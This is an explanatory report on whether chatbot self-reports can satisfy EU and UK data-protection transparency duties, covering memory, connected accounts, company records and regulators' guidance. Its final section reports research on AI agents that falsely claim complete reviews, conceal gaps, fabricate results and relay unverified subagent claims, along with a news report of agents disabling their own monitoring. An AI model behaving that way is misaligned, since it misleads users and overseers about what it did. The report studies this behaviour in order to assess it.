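# Meeting data-protection transparency rights through what a chatbot says

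## Transparency rights and where a chatbot's data are kept

Data-protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom gives people a right to find out what organisations do with information about them. Someone who uses a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude may try to exercise that right by asking it, "What do you know about me?" The chatbot usually gives a fluent answer within seconds, but it is hard to say whether that answer can meet the legal duty, because "you" can refer to the company or to the program that writes the reply.

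When a user asks a chatbot what data "you" hold about them, "you" legally means the company. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy statute, places its duties on the organisation that decides how to use people's data, and that organisation must answer for every system it runs, including its payment database and security logs. The language model inside the chatbot has no legal duties. It takes in text and produces a likely continuation. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) describes ChatGPT as "predicting the words most likely to appear next" and advises users not to rely on the factual accuracy of the output. So a question about everything the company holds goes to a component that can draw only on its training and the text the company's software gives it.

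### The legal terms

*CHAPTER I*, published by Luxembourg's data-protection regulator, the CNPD, reprints the GDPR's definitions. The GDPR defines personal data very broadly, as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Even a note that someone prefers short answers is personal data once a company stores it with that person's account. The definition of "processing" is equally broad and includes collecting, storing, consulting and erasing data. The GDPR defines data concerning health separately and protects them more strictly than most other kinds.

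Since leaving the EU, the UK has had its own version of the GDPR, the UK GDPR, which the government publishes as *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) and updates with British amendments. The EU is negotiating a reform of its version, but the core definition of "personal data" may well survive. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that the member states had agreed to defend the existing wording.

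A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. For a consumer chatbot, the controller is normally the company whose name is on the product. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024), for example, named OpenAI OpCo, LLC as controller for people living in the UK. The controller is less obvious when one business builds a chatbot on another's model. The EU training text *Transparency towards Stakeholders* describes a hospital that builds a chatbot on a ready-made language model. The supplier is unlikely to give the hospital full access to the model's configuration, yet the hospital remains responsible for the processing it controls. OpenAI's European policy excludes content that the company handles for business customers and refers instead to its agreements with those customers. Different companies may therefore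 have the legal duty to answer "What do you know about me?", even when their chatbots run on the same model and give near-identical replies.

Three transparency rights matter here. A privacy notice is the information a controller must give people about its use of their data, whether or not they ask. In an access request, a person asks a controller to confirm whether it holds data about them, give details of how it uses the data, and provide a copy. The right to explanation entitles people to meaningful information about how an automated decision about them was made, but not about everything an AI system does. The GDPR sets different requirements for each, but the controller is responsible for providing the information in all three cases.

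### Where the data sit

Each time a user sends a message, the company's software assembles a text and passes it to the model. This text contains the conversation so far and usually much more. Saying that the model can "read" something while answering means that the software has put it into this text or that the model can have it fetched. Other data the company stores do not affect the reply, even when they are relevant to the question.

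The model can read **the current conversation and the system prompt**. The system prompt is a block of instructions and facts that the company places before the user's first message, and the user usually can't see it. It may contain personal data that the user never typed. For example, OpenAI estimates a device's general location from its internet address, partly for security and partly to make responses more accurate. A product that does this can give the model the place name in the system prompt. In a very long conversation, the software may drop or condense the oldest messages. The model can then no longer read their exact wording, even though the user can still scroll up to them.

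**Saved memory and past chats.** Saved memory consists of facts about a user that the assistant stores and reuses in later conversations. The model can read an entry once the software has loaded it. When OpenAI introduced saved memory in 2024, it was a list of separate notes. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes the move to a summary that a background process writes from many conversations and revises over time. The stored text is then the system's digest of what the user wrote, and it can change without the user doing anything.

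The company keeps full transcripts of past chats in a separate store, but the model sees none of them unless the software retrieves some part. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system does not search a user's history for every response, and the memory summary that users can open leaves out some details. Anthropic likewise treats Claude's memory, which is on by default for its consumer plans, and past-chat search as two features. A model may therefore accurately describe the memory it can see but leave out transcripts that the company still holds.

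Users often know little about what is in saved memory, because they did not put it there. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, who had obtained their data under the GDPR and donated them. For 96% of the entries, the message that triggered the entry contained no explicit request to remember anything. The memories of 35% of the participants included health information, although OpenAI's documentation described a system trained not to store sensitive facts unless asked. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that over 95% of entries were made without an explicit request. They also found that the system tended to record a passing complaint about a symptom as a lasting trait of the person.

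Both teams identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember this", so they would have missed users who hinted at the same wish in other words. Even if they missed many such requests, most entries would still be unrequested. Both teams also studied the older list of separate notes, so their percentages may not apply to the background summary.

Dash and colleagues had a language model label each entry against the legal text of the GDPR, and they report that 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. For someone answering an access request, this figure is almost certainly too low. Every entry belonged to a particular person's account and was there because it said something about that person or their wishes, so nearly all of them are personal data under the wording of the definition. The 28% is better read as the share of entries that look personal in isolation.

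Companies set different limits on storing sensitive facts. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026, describes a setting that users must turn on before Claude saves sensitive topics to memory. It also describes some kinds of information, such as government identity numbers and immigration status, that Claude does not store there at all. These limits apply to memory, so an identity number that a user types into a chat is still in the transcript.

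**Connected accounts.** A connected account is an outside source, such as e-mail or a calendar, that the user lets the assistant read. When the model requests data from the account, the software fetches the matching messages or appointments and adds them to the text of the conversation. Before then, the model may have no information about the account except that it is connected, so it cannot tell the user what a calendar contains without requesting the data. Afterwards, the conversation holds a second copy of what was fetched. According to OpenAI's help page, disconnecting an app stops future access but does not delete past conversations that already used the app's content.

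**Company records outside the chat** are usually the largest gap in what a chatbot can report about a user's data. OpenAI's European policy lists payment details and transaction history, device identifiers, logs of how people use the service and, for users of its free and cheapest plans, a history of the advertisements they have viewed. It also says advertisers may supply information about a person's purchases. The chatbot can work without any of this passing through the model, and in the ordinary design the model cannot read it.

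The data kept about a chatbot's users can also include safety records. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that when automated systems flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. These scores are information about identifiable users, who may not know the scores exist.

Deletion adds to these records. When a user asks OpenAI to erase their data, the company keeps a record of the request to show that it complied. When a user deletes a saved memory, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days. During that time, a chatbot's statement that the entry is not in its memory can be true even though the controller still holds a copy.

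A company could build a tool that lets the model look up a bill or a safety flag, and some customer-service chatbots do read account records. Whether the model can access a record is a design decision, and the controller's duty to disclose the record does not depend on that decision.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training that determine its output. If the training data included text about a person, the weights may retain traces of it. The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's national regulators. The board considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even when nobody designed the model to reveal such data. It also accepts that models usually contain no isolable records, only numbers that express probabilities. Regulators should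 treat a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of extracting data about the people in its training set or obtaining such data through ordinary queries. They must judge this case by case.

A model's weights shape every word it produces, but it cannot search them for a name and list what it finds, so it would be misleading to say either that it can read its weights or that it cannot. Asked about a person, it may produce a true fact, a false one or nothing. The EDPB notes that data drawn from a model can be inaccurate because they are statistical inferences, and a lack of output does not prove that the weights contain nothing about the person. Deleting chats does not remove data from the weights. Anthropic says that a deleted chat will not go into future training, but that data remain in models it has already trained.

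### The design problem and the example assistant

Before today's chatbots existed, Belen Sağlam and Nurse (2020) asked how a chatbot should keep users informed about the use of their data and give them access to the data it holds. In *Is your chatbot GDPR compliant?*, a three-page paper for a conference on conversational interfaces, they called the tension between useful personal chatbots and privacy "thus far unaddressed". They worried that a chatbot might miss or misunderstand personal data because it has to pick them out of dialogue, whereas an ordinary application keeps them in labelled database fields. Handing over the whole conversation would avoid both errors, but they thought it "not at all user friendly". The paper reports no experiment and proposes no finished design.

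Belen Sağlam and Nurse's account of the problem has held up fairly well, with one change. They imagined a system that would extract the personal facts when the user asked for them. Chatbots with saved memory now do much of this in advance, so a misreading can influence replies for months before anyone asks. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the memory entries they studied to be directly grounded in what the user had written, so roughly one in six was not. They say little about the other stores, though, and a controller that exported only the memory list would omit the data held in most of the places described above.

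In this fictional example, a single company runs a general-purpose consumer chatbot and is the controller. The company holds 20 items about one user.

| What the company holds | Items | Can the model read it while answering? |
|---|---|---|
| Saved-memory entries, 2 of them about health | 14 | Yes. The software loads all of them into every conversation |
| City-level location | 1 | Yes. It is in the system prompt |
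| Calendar connection | 1 | On demand, by searching the calendar |
| Chat history | 1 | The current chat, yes; earlier chats only by searching them |
| E-mail address | 1 | No. It is in the account database |
| Payment record | 1 | No. It is in the billing system |
| Safety-review log | 1 | No. Only the safety team's software can open it |

When the user types "What do you know about me?", the model's context already contains 15 complete items, the memory entries and the city. The model can retrieve two more, the calendar and the chat history, by running a search. It cannot access the e-mail address, the payment record or the safety-review log, however well it performs, so the company would have to add them from its own records.

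The count is rough. The chat history counts as one item, although it may contain thousands of messages, and a search returns only the passages that match. The table also omits the trained weights, because the company cannot isolate an entry about this user in them. Under the EDPB's opinion, that inability alone would not justify telling the user that the model contains nothing about them.

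## Which legal duties a chat reply can carry

The GDPR does not prescribe a medium for privacy information, so a company may give some of it through its chatbot. But the rules on timing, completeness and proof are harder to meet in a chat. Even an accurate reply will often break one of these rules if it appears only after the user asks a question.

### Form: writing, speech and icons

Article 12(1) of the GDPR sets the standard for privacy notices and for replies to people who exercise their rights. The information must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language. The controller must give it in writing "or by other means, including where appropriate, by electronic means". The controller may also give it orally if the person asks and the controller has proof of their identity from another source.

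The most detailed interpretation of these words is in *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017, revised April 2018), by the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the EDPB. Under the guidelines, information is easily accessible when people do not have to hunt for it, and one example is an answer to a natural-language question "through a chatbot interface". Text in a chat window is therefore an acceptable electronic means of providing information.

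Conversation has some advantages. In its guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party acknowledged an "inherent tension" between giving people everything the GDPR requires and keeping it concise. A chatbot mostly avoids this tension when it answers a single question in two sentences. The Working Party also called for vocabulary suited to children where many children use a service, and for attention to people with disabilities. A chatbot can rephrase a paragraph about legal bases for a twelve-year-old, which a fixed page cannot do.

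The plain-language requirement is harder for a language model to meet. The Article 29 Working Party wanted statements to be "concrete and definitive" and told controllers to avoid words such as "may", "might", "some" and "often". It rejected the sentence "We may use your personal data to develop new services" because readers cannot tell what the services are or how their data would help develop them. A chatbot reply such as "I may have access to some information from your earlier chats" has the same problem.

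Some required details are also too specific for a model to state reliably unless the company's software puts them into its context. The Working Party's view is that users should be able to work out how long the company will keep their own data, so telling them that it keeps data for as long as necessary is not enough. In most cases, the company should also name the organisations that receive the data and the non-EU countries it sends the data to.

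The GDPR sets extra conditions for oral information, which matter mainly for voice modes because a typed chat counts as written information. Anyone may ask a voice assistant how long the company keeps recordings without proving who they are, because the company owes general privacy information to future customers too. But before the assistant reads out one person's data in response to an access request, the company must verify the requester's identity with more than their own claim. Otherwise, a visitor who talks to a shared kitchen speaker might hear the example user's 14 memory entries, including the two about health.

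The Article 29 Working Party also wanted people to be able to replay recorded messages. It expected controllers to keep a record of the request, any identity check and the fact that they gave the information. A voice model that generates a new answer each time has no recorded message to replay, so the company would have to store the audio or a transcript.

Article 12(5) adds that the information must normally be free. The Working Party took this to mean that a company cannot make the information conditional on a purchase. A chatbot therefore cannot be the only source of privacy information if it stops answering free users at a message limit until they pay or their allowance renews.

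Under Article 12(7), a controller may add standardised icons to the information but cannot replace the text with them. Icons shown on a screen must be machine-readable. They work only if everyone in the EU recognises the same symbols, and the GDPR leaves the European Commission to develop them. A company's own padlock or "memory updated" symbol may help users notice something, but it does not fulfil any part of the duty to inform them.

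### Timing

When a controller collects data from the person concerned, Article 13 requires it to provide the information "at the time when personal data are obtained". Collection includes observing people as well as recording what they type. The example assistant's software estimates the user's city when a session opens, before the user writes anything, so a privacy notice given only in answer to a question comes too late. For free services, the Article 29 Working Party placed the deadline before sign-up. For apps, it wanted the information in the app store before download, and afterwards never more than "two taps away". Before sign-up or download, the user has no chat in which to ask.

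Saved memory makes the timing problem worse. According to the Article 29 Working Party, a controller that intends to create inferred data about people must tell them so when it collects the original data, and must name the categories of inference. This seems to cover an assistant that turns a remark about back pain into a stored note about the user's health. Dash and colleagues found that users rarely request these entries. Users therefore often have no particular reason to ask about memory, so the explanation has to come before the first entry.

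Article 14 covers personal data that the controller did not get from the person it describes. The controller must inform that person within a reasonable period of at most one month, or sooner if it first contacts the person or passes the data to someone else. When the example assistant reads a calendar, it may find the name of a colleague or a therapist who has never used the product, and a reply to the account holder cannot inform the colleague or therapist.

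A controller can sometimes avoid contacting such people if doing so would take disproportionate effort. The Article 29 Working Party did not want controllers to use this exception routinely outside archiving, research and statistics, although it accepted it for a large hospital that collects the names of patients' next of kin. A chatbot company might argue that its position is similar, but even if that argument succeeds, the company must still make the information publicly available, for instance on its website. A chat that only account holders can open would not meet that requirement.

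Providers must also tell users about later changes in how they use data. The example user might connect the calendar six months after signing up. The Article 29 Working Party discussed a similar case, in which an e-mail provider adds instant messaging and asks for a telephone number. The provider must explain the new use of data at that point, and as best practice it should also repeat the full notice and mark what is new. If a provider wants to use existing data for a new purpose, it must tell people before the new processing starts, with enough time for them to object.

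For other substantial changes to a notice, the Working Party recommended a dedicated message, such as an e-mail or a pop-up, well before the changes take effect. It considered it unfair to just tell users to check the notice regularly. A chat message can announce a change only to users who return before it takes effect.

### The duties one by one

A chat message can be scripted, meaning the company's software displays wording that a person fixed in advance, or generated, meaning the model composes a reply to a question. The table covers both. It also includes one duty from another statute, the EU's AI Act, because people easily confuse it with a privacy notice.

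| Duty | What the controller must provide | When | Can a chat reply satisfy it? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice about data collected from the person (Article 13) | Its identity, purposes, legal basis, recipients, transfers abroad, storage periods and the person's rights | When it obtains the data | In part | A scripted message can give the main points, but collection starts before any question and the full text needs a fixed place |
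| Notice about data from elsewhere (Article 14) | The same, plus the source and categories of data | Within one month at most, and sooner if it contacts the person or discloses the data | In part | The chat reaches only people who use it |
| Notice of a new purpose (Articles 13(3) and 14(4)) | The new purpose and related details | Before the new processing starts | In part | Inactive users will miss a message in the chat |
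| Notice of the right to object (Article 21(4)) | That the person can object to direct marketing and to certain other uses | At the first communication, separately from other information | Alone, if scripted | The message is short, and the software can show it without waiting for a question |
| Help with exercising rights (Article 12(2)) | A workable way to make a request | Whenever the person wants to make one | In part | The chat can take a request and pass it on, but people who have lost their account need another route |
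| Access request (Article 15) | Confirmation, details of use and a copy of the data | Normally within one month of the request | In part | The model cannot read every record, so the company must add the rest |
| Information about automated decisions (Articles 13–15) | That they take place, meaningful information about the logic, and the consequences | In the notice and again on request | In part | The chat can present an explanation, but its content must come from the actual decision process |
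| Warning of a high-risk data breach (Article 34) | What happened, the likely consequences, the measures taken and a contact | Without undue delay | Not at all as an answer | People cannot ask about a breach they have not heard of |
| Proof of compliance (Article 5(2)) | Evidence that it gave the required information | When a regulator asks | Not at all | The company needs its own records, and a model's claim to have informed someone is not one |
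| Disclosure that the user is dealing with AI (AI Act, Article 50(1)) | That they are interacting with an AI system | By the first interaction | Alone, if scripted | One clear sentence is enough |

Only two duties in the table are marked "alone", and a scripted sentence fulfils both. None of the duties requires the model to compose an answer. Generated replies can help people understand information the company has already given them, or find the relevant part of it.

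Since August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied to the provider, broadly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, except where the situation makes the presence of AI obvious. The provider may not be the controller. In the hospital example from *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, the software supplier might have the AI Act duty while the hospital owes patients the privacy notice. A patient who reads "You are chatting with an AI assistant" does not learn who stores the conversation or for how long. If the privacy notice is buried in a menu, even a complete one might leave the patient unsure whether a nurse is typing.

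### Regulators' guidance and its legal weight

Guidelines interpret the GDPR but do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final word on its meaning. They still matter because the regulators who wrote them also investigate complaints. The EDPB endorsed the Working Party's transparency guidelines in 2018, so a European controller that departs from them should expect to explain why. The UK regulator issues its own guidance.

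The Article 29 Working Party, the UK regulator and the Spanish regulator have all published advice relevant to chatbots, but none of them rules directly on self-reports, meaning an assistant's own statements about its data, tools, instructions or reasons. A designer has to infer their likely views from what they wrote about related problems.

The Article 29 Working Party's approval of chatbot interfaces in its transparency guidelines plainly covers a bot that retrieves the right paragraph of a notice, but it is much less clear that it covers a model that describes its own access to data in new words each time. The guidelines list chatbots next to FAQs and pop-ups, which also deliver prepared text. In early 2018, consumer chatbots mostly matched a question to an answer that someone had written beforehand.

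On a device without a screen, a spoken answer may be the only thing the user gets from the device itself. For these devices, the Article 29 Working Party suggested printed instructions, QR codes and a web address on the packaging, with audio as a possible addition. In *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants*, the EDPB wanted people to be able to exercise their rights through simple voice commands. That supports conversation as a way to make a request, but it does not make the assistant's spoken account of its records a complete response.

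In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* mentions self-description once, listing "a window where the agent describes what it is doing" among the features that let people review an agent's work in real time. The passage describes current products and does not address whether such descriptions are accurate or meet any duty.

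Other parts of the chapter suggest caution. An agent may need to document its decisions, and the ICO wanted that documentation to be "readable, verifiable and accurate". It said organisations may also need a separate monitoring system to read the logs and intervene. It warned that opaque tool calls and exchanges between agents can make it hard to tell what data a system is using. If an assistant delegates a search to another agent, the assistant's context may contain only the result, in which case it cannot report everything the other agent read.

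The ICO was firm that autonomy does not reduce the controller's duties. Before processing begins, organisations must work out how they will meet their transparency obligations, and they must give people privacy information when collecting data directly from them. The chapter also discusses the separate duty to keep personal data accurate. UK law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". An assistant that wrongly tells a user "I have a note that you are diabetic" has arguably produced inaccurate personal data as well as a wrong answer about its memory.

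*Recommendations for users in the use of chatbots with artificial intelligence*, a one-page guide from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, is advice to consumers and creates no duty for companies. It tells people to check that a chatbot has a privacy policy that identifies the controller and explains how to exercise their rights, and to look for information on whether the chatbot keeps learning from conversations. It also warns that nobody guarantees that what a chatbot tells them is correct. The warning is not specific to questions about privacy, but a user who follows the advice will look for the controller's identity in the policy and treat the chatbot's own answer with some suspicion.

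Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) covers its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025 and includes a chapter on transparency. In this voluntary process, companies discuss a product with the regulator before launch, and the regulator tries to influence the design. The Commission distinguishes this work from formal inquiries, which can end in a decision that orders changes or imposes a fine. Its observations therefore help a company anticipate the questions it will face, but they have less legal weight than such a decision.

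### Chat as a layer and chat as a substitute

The existing guidance supports two readings of what a chatbot may do. Under the more permissive reading, a chat answer is a valid layer of a layered notice. The short first layer of such a notice gives the controller's identity, the purposes of the processing and the person's rights, and describes any processing that has a large effect or might surprise people. Further layers give the detail.

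The Article 29 Working Party also described push notices, which a company shows when they become relevant, and pull notices, which people consult when they wish. A prompt that appears as the user connects a calendar is a push notice, and an answer to "Why do you need my calendar?" is a pull notice. In its guidelines, the Working Party left room for other innovative methods, welcomed information tailored to the individual, and mentioned privacy notices that cover only the processing of a particular user's data. On this view, a chatbot that explains calendar access only to people who have connected a calendar does what the regulators wanted.

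On the stricter reading, chat cannot replace a stable text that is the same for everyone. The Article 29 Working Party recommended that all the information also be available in one place or one complete document. Several of its other recommendations depend on such a text. The layers of a notice must not conflict, and a company can check this only against a fixed statement of the facts. The company must announce substantial changes, which requires a definite earlier version. If it omits information that a user already has, it must be able to document what the user received and when, and that nothing has changed since. A company whose model phrases the notice differently for every user could document this only by keeping and checking a transcript of each conversation.

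A defender of the permissive reading can point out that the single document is a recommendation. Article 13 requires the controller to provide the information and does not mention a document. In principle, a company could give every required item in conversation and have no other notice. It would still have to show that each user received each item on time, including users who never asked about privacy. It could do this by making every user go through a scripted sequence before the first message, but that sequence would itself be a stable text, delivered as chat messages.

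The guidelines allow tailoring, translation and simpler language for children, so the stricter reading goes too far in requiring that everyone receive the same words. The underlying facts still have to agree. Two users on the same plan may get differently worded answers about how long the company keeps their chats, but both answers should give the same period.

On balance, a chat can play the role the permissive reading gives it, but it needs a complete published notice as well, as the stricter reading requires. The two readings still lead to different results when the chatbot contradicts a correct notice. Suppose the example company's notice explains that the safety-review log is kept after a user deletes a chat, but the assistant tells the user that deletion removes everything. The company could argue that it met Article 13 through the notice. A regulator could answer that the notice and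 the chatbot's reply conflict, and that the user relied on the false reply.

The regulator would have the better argument, at least where the company presents the chatbot as a source of privacy information. The consistency requirement in the guidelines applies to every layer, and the GDPR separately requires fair and transparent processing. A disclaimer that the assistant can make mistakes would help only a little, because users would still not know which statements were wrong. The company must therefore keep every generated answer about privacy consistent with its notice. If it cannot do this reliably, it can have the assistant show the relevant passage of the notice unchanged, or link to it.

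### Pending changes to the law

The EU's proposed reform, the Digital Omnibus, has not yet changed any of these rules. The member states' governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White noted that negotiations on a final text start only when the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Parliament expects to reach one in February, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' agreement. On this timetable, there will be no deal by the end of 2026, as EU leaders had called for in March.

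The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is a June draft of the governments' position and may differ from the October text. It would relax the Article 13 duty for simple relationships in which the customer can be expected to know who is using the data and why, such as that between a craftsman and their clients. It treats small-scale membership administration by sports clubs similarly. The relaxation would apply only if the controller collects little data and its processing is neither complex nor likely to create a high risk. A general-purpose chatbot with saved memory and calendar access would almost certainly not qualify.

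According to a recital in the same draft, controllers outside the exception may use a layered approach and let users navigate to further information. Recitals are introductory passages that guide interpretation but don't create rules of their own. If this one stays in the final text, layered notices will have support in the legislation as well as in regulators' guidelines. That would help the case for chat as one layer, but the draft does not suggest that one layer is enough by itself. The Council of the EU also proposed to make it easier for controllers to refuse abusive access requests, and to clarify when a contract can justify a fully automated decision.

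In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already limited the search that a controller must make for an access request to what is reasonable and proportionate, and has loosened the restrictions on automated decisions. The basic standard in Article 12(1) remains, so the Act gives no new reason to treat a chat reply as a complete notice. The ICO has promised to clarify its expectations for agents as it develops a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. That code would be a natural place to address self-reports.

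Enforcement may clarify the existing law sooner than legislation does. On 19 March 2026 the EDPB launched a joint action on transparency, in which 25 national regulators are examining how well controllers comply with Articles 12, 13 and 14, according to the Irish Computer Society's *EDPB launches its CEF action for 2026 on transparency and information obligations* (2026). The EDPB's *CEF 2026* links to announcements from the French, Spanish and Italian regulators, among others. The work includes formal investigations and fact-finding across several sectors, and Digital Watch's *EU watchdogs launch GDPR transparency sweep* adds that a consolidated report will guide follow-up measures. The action is not specific to chatbots, but a company that relies on one to inform its users should be ready to show a regulator the complete notice, when users first saw it, and a record of what the chatbot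 told them.

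## How accurately assistants describe their own data access

A company that lets its chatbot answer privacy questions needs to know how often the answers are true. No published experiment seems to have measured this directly by asking assistants what data they can read and comparing their replies with what the software had given them. In tests of related abilities, such as reporting their own actions correctly and mentioning what influenced an answer, models mostly do poorly, although they do much better when the correct answer is in the text they are given.

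### How a false answer comes about

When a user types "Do you know where I am?", the example assistant's model generates a likely continuation of the text in its context. Unless the company has built a separate check, nothing compares the reply with the company's databases. A reply such as "I don't have access to your location" can therefore be false without any intent to deceive.

The simplest cause of error is a question about something outside the text the software gives the model, such as whether the company keeps a safety file on the user. The model cannot tell whether a record does not exist or was left out of that text, so even a confident "no" is a guess.

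A model may also repeat what older chatbots said about themselves. For years many chatbots correctly said that they could not remember earlier conversations, and such statements are common in the text that newer models learn from. A chatbot with saved memory can therefore still say that it has none. *Conversations over Clicks* (2025) gives a small example of an outdated self-description. A chatbot said its training data ended in December 2022, when they actually ended in December 2023. The researcher using it noticed the error only later, during data analysis.

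Software can insert personal data into a prompt without labeling its source. Suppose the example assistant's system prompt includes the user's city but not that the company estimated it from an internet address. The model can use the city for a weather forecast, but it has no information about how the company got it. If the user asks, the model might answer that they mentioned it earlier, which is plausible because people usually learn such things that way.

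Models can infer even their own technical settings from surface clues. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model seemed to identify its own "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Song and colleagues later found that the model's answer followed the style of the text it had just written, whatever the real setting was, so anyone reading that text could have made the same guess.

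A company can connect its assistant to calendars after training without altering the model's weights, so anything the model learned about itself in training may be out of date. A correct answer about its data access then depends on whether the software describes the new tool in the model's context. A software update can also change what an assistant does without changing the model. For example, one user's bug report attributed a Claude model's reluctance to delegate work to a line that Anthropic's coding tool had added to the prompt for that model alone.

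Finally, instructions can forbid a topic. A company may tell its model to keep the system prompt confidential, perhaps to make attacks harder. If the prompt includes the user's city, the instruction covers that too, and the model can easily comply by saying "I don't have that information." The company did choose to restrict what the model says, but whoever wrote the instruction may never have thought about privacy questions.

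### Four kinds of error

These causes lead to four kinds of false or misleading self-report. The replies below are invented, but the facts are those of the example assistant.

| Error | Meaning | Example reply | The facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False denial | The assistant denies access that it has | "I don't know what city you're in." | The city is in the system prompt |
| False admission | The assistant claims access that it lacks, or a reading that never happened | "I've checked your payment record." | The model cannot read the billing system |
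| Omission | The reply leaves out data but looks complete | "Here is what I remember about you", followed by 12 entries | Saved memory holds 14 entries, and the missing 2 are about health |
| Invented cause | The assistant gives a false source or reason | "I suggested that café because you said you live nearby." | The user never said so, and the software supplied the city |

When an assistant falsely says it has access to data, users can sometimes expose the error by asking to see the data. False denials and omissions are harder to notice because the user would already need to know what was missing. They are also the most damaging errors in a reply to an access request, since people make these requests to find out what the company holds. An invented cause does the most harm when someone wants an explanation.

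A short reply to a casual question does not have to list everything. An omission becomes an error when the user could reasonably take the reply as complete.

### Misstatements in real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest collection of real conversations that bears on this question. The 391,562 messages come from an unusual group of users, 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The researchers used a language model to label the messages with 28 codes, one of which covers chatbots that misrepresent their own capabilities, for instance by claiming to access private data or promising to keep information private.

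The labelling model applied this code to 83,342 chatbot messages, on average 36.7% of the chatbot messages in each person's log. That percentage is not a reliable error rate. When Moore and colleagues checked the code on 20 messages, the model had flagged 14, but the majority of human raters agreed with only 5 of those flags. The three raters were unanimous on 12 of the 20 messages. The code also covers every kind of ability, including physical actions that a chatbot described in romantic role play.

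Every participant's log contained at least five flagged messages, so misstatements about capabilities probably occur in many long conversations of this kind. The logs cannot show how often these misstatements concern personal data, but one user complained to a chatbot about its access to their material: "sometimes you tell me you do, sometimes you tell me you don't". Unless the product had changed between answers, at least one of them was false.

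### Claims about files read and actions taken

The closest experimental evidence concerns agents that report on files they were supposed to read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or turning a software team's backlog into a plan. The researchers counted content as read when it entered the agent's context, which is also the relevant test of a chatbot's access to personal data. They could then compare each agent's final report with a record of what it had read.

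Smyth and colleagues ran each of the five jobs 20 times per model, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of them, which left 1,140 runs. The files fitted within every model's context window. The researchers did not break any tools or tell agents to hide anything, and they asked the agents in the prompts to report the scope of their review. Their standard for coverage was very lenient, since a single line unique to a file was enough for the file to count as covered.

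Even so, the agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review in its final report, which is a false admission in the terms used above. It did not mention the gap in another 27.5%, which are omissions, and disclosed it in only 19.6%. In total, 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

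The type of error varied between models. In its incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage 59.0% of the time but never simply left the gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but left the gap unmentioned in 65.9%. A company that checked its assistant only for false statements would have thought Grok-4.6 fairly reliable. Stronger models were not more honest about incomplete work in either of the two model families that Smyth and colleagues compared for capability.

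The false claims also hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that disclosed an incomplete review missed 76.8%, but they had warned their users.

In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of a job. Most models read more files when they used subagents. When a review with subagents was still incomplete, the report failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". This supports the ICO's concern that exchanges between agents can make it hard to tell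 what data a system has used.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work. An assistant that admits to a gap can look worse to a grader than one that claims to have finished, especially if the grader sees only the final answer. They did not test this explanation, but the history of OpenAI's o3 model supports it. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce investigated a pre-release version of o3 and found that it claimed to have taken actions it had not. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested came out after that change, and 93.6% of the models' incomplete runs were still misleading.

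These percentages do not apply directly to a chatbot that answers a privacy question. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs long and demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also used a language model to classify the reports. Answering a question such as "What is in your memory?" takes much less work than a code audit. A privacy question resembles the experiment more closely when the assistant must search a year of chats and then state whether it looked at all of them.

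*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with problems such as broken tools or mismatched sources of information. The agents typically hid the failure by guessing results, switching to other sources without saying so, or fabricating files. A chatbot with a connected calendar would be doing the same if it invented an appointment after a failed search. The problem also occurs outside experiments. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied an action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

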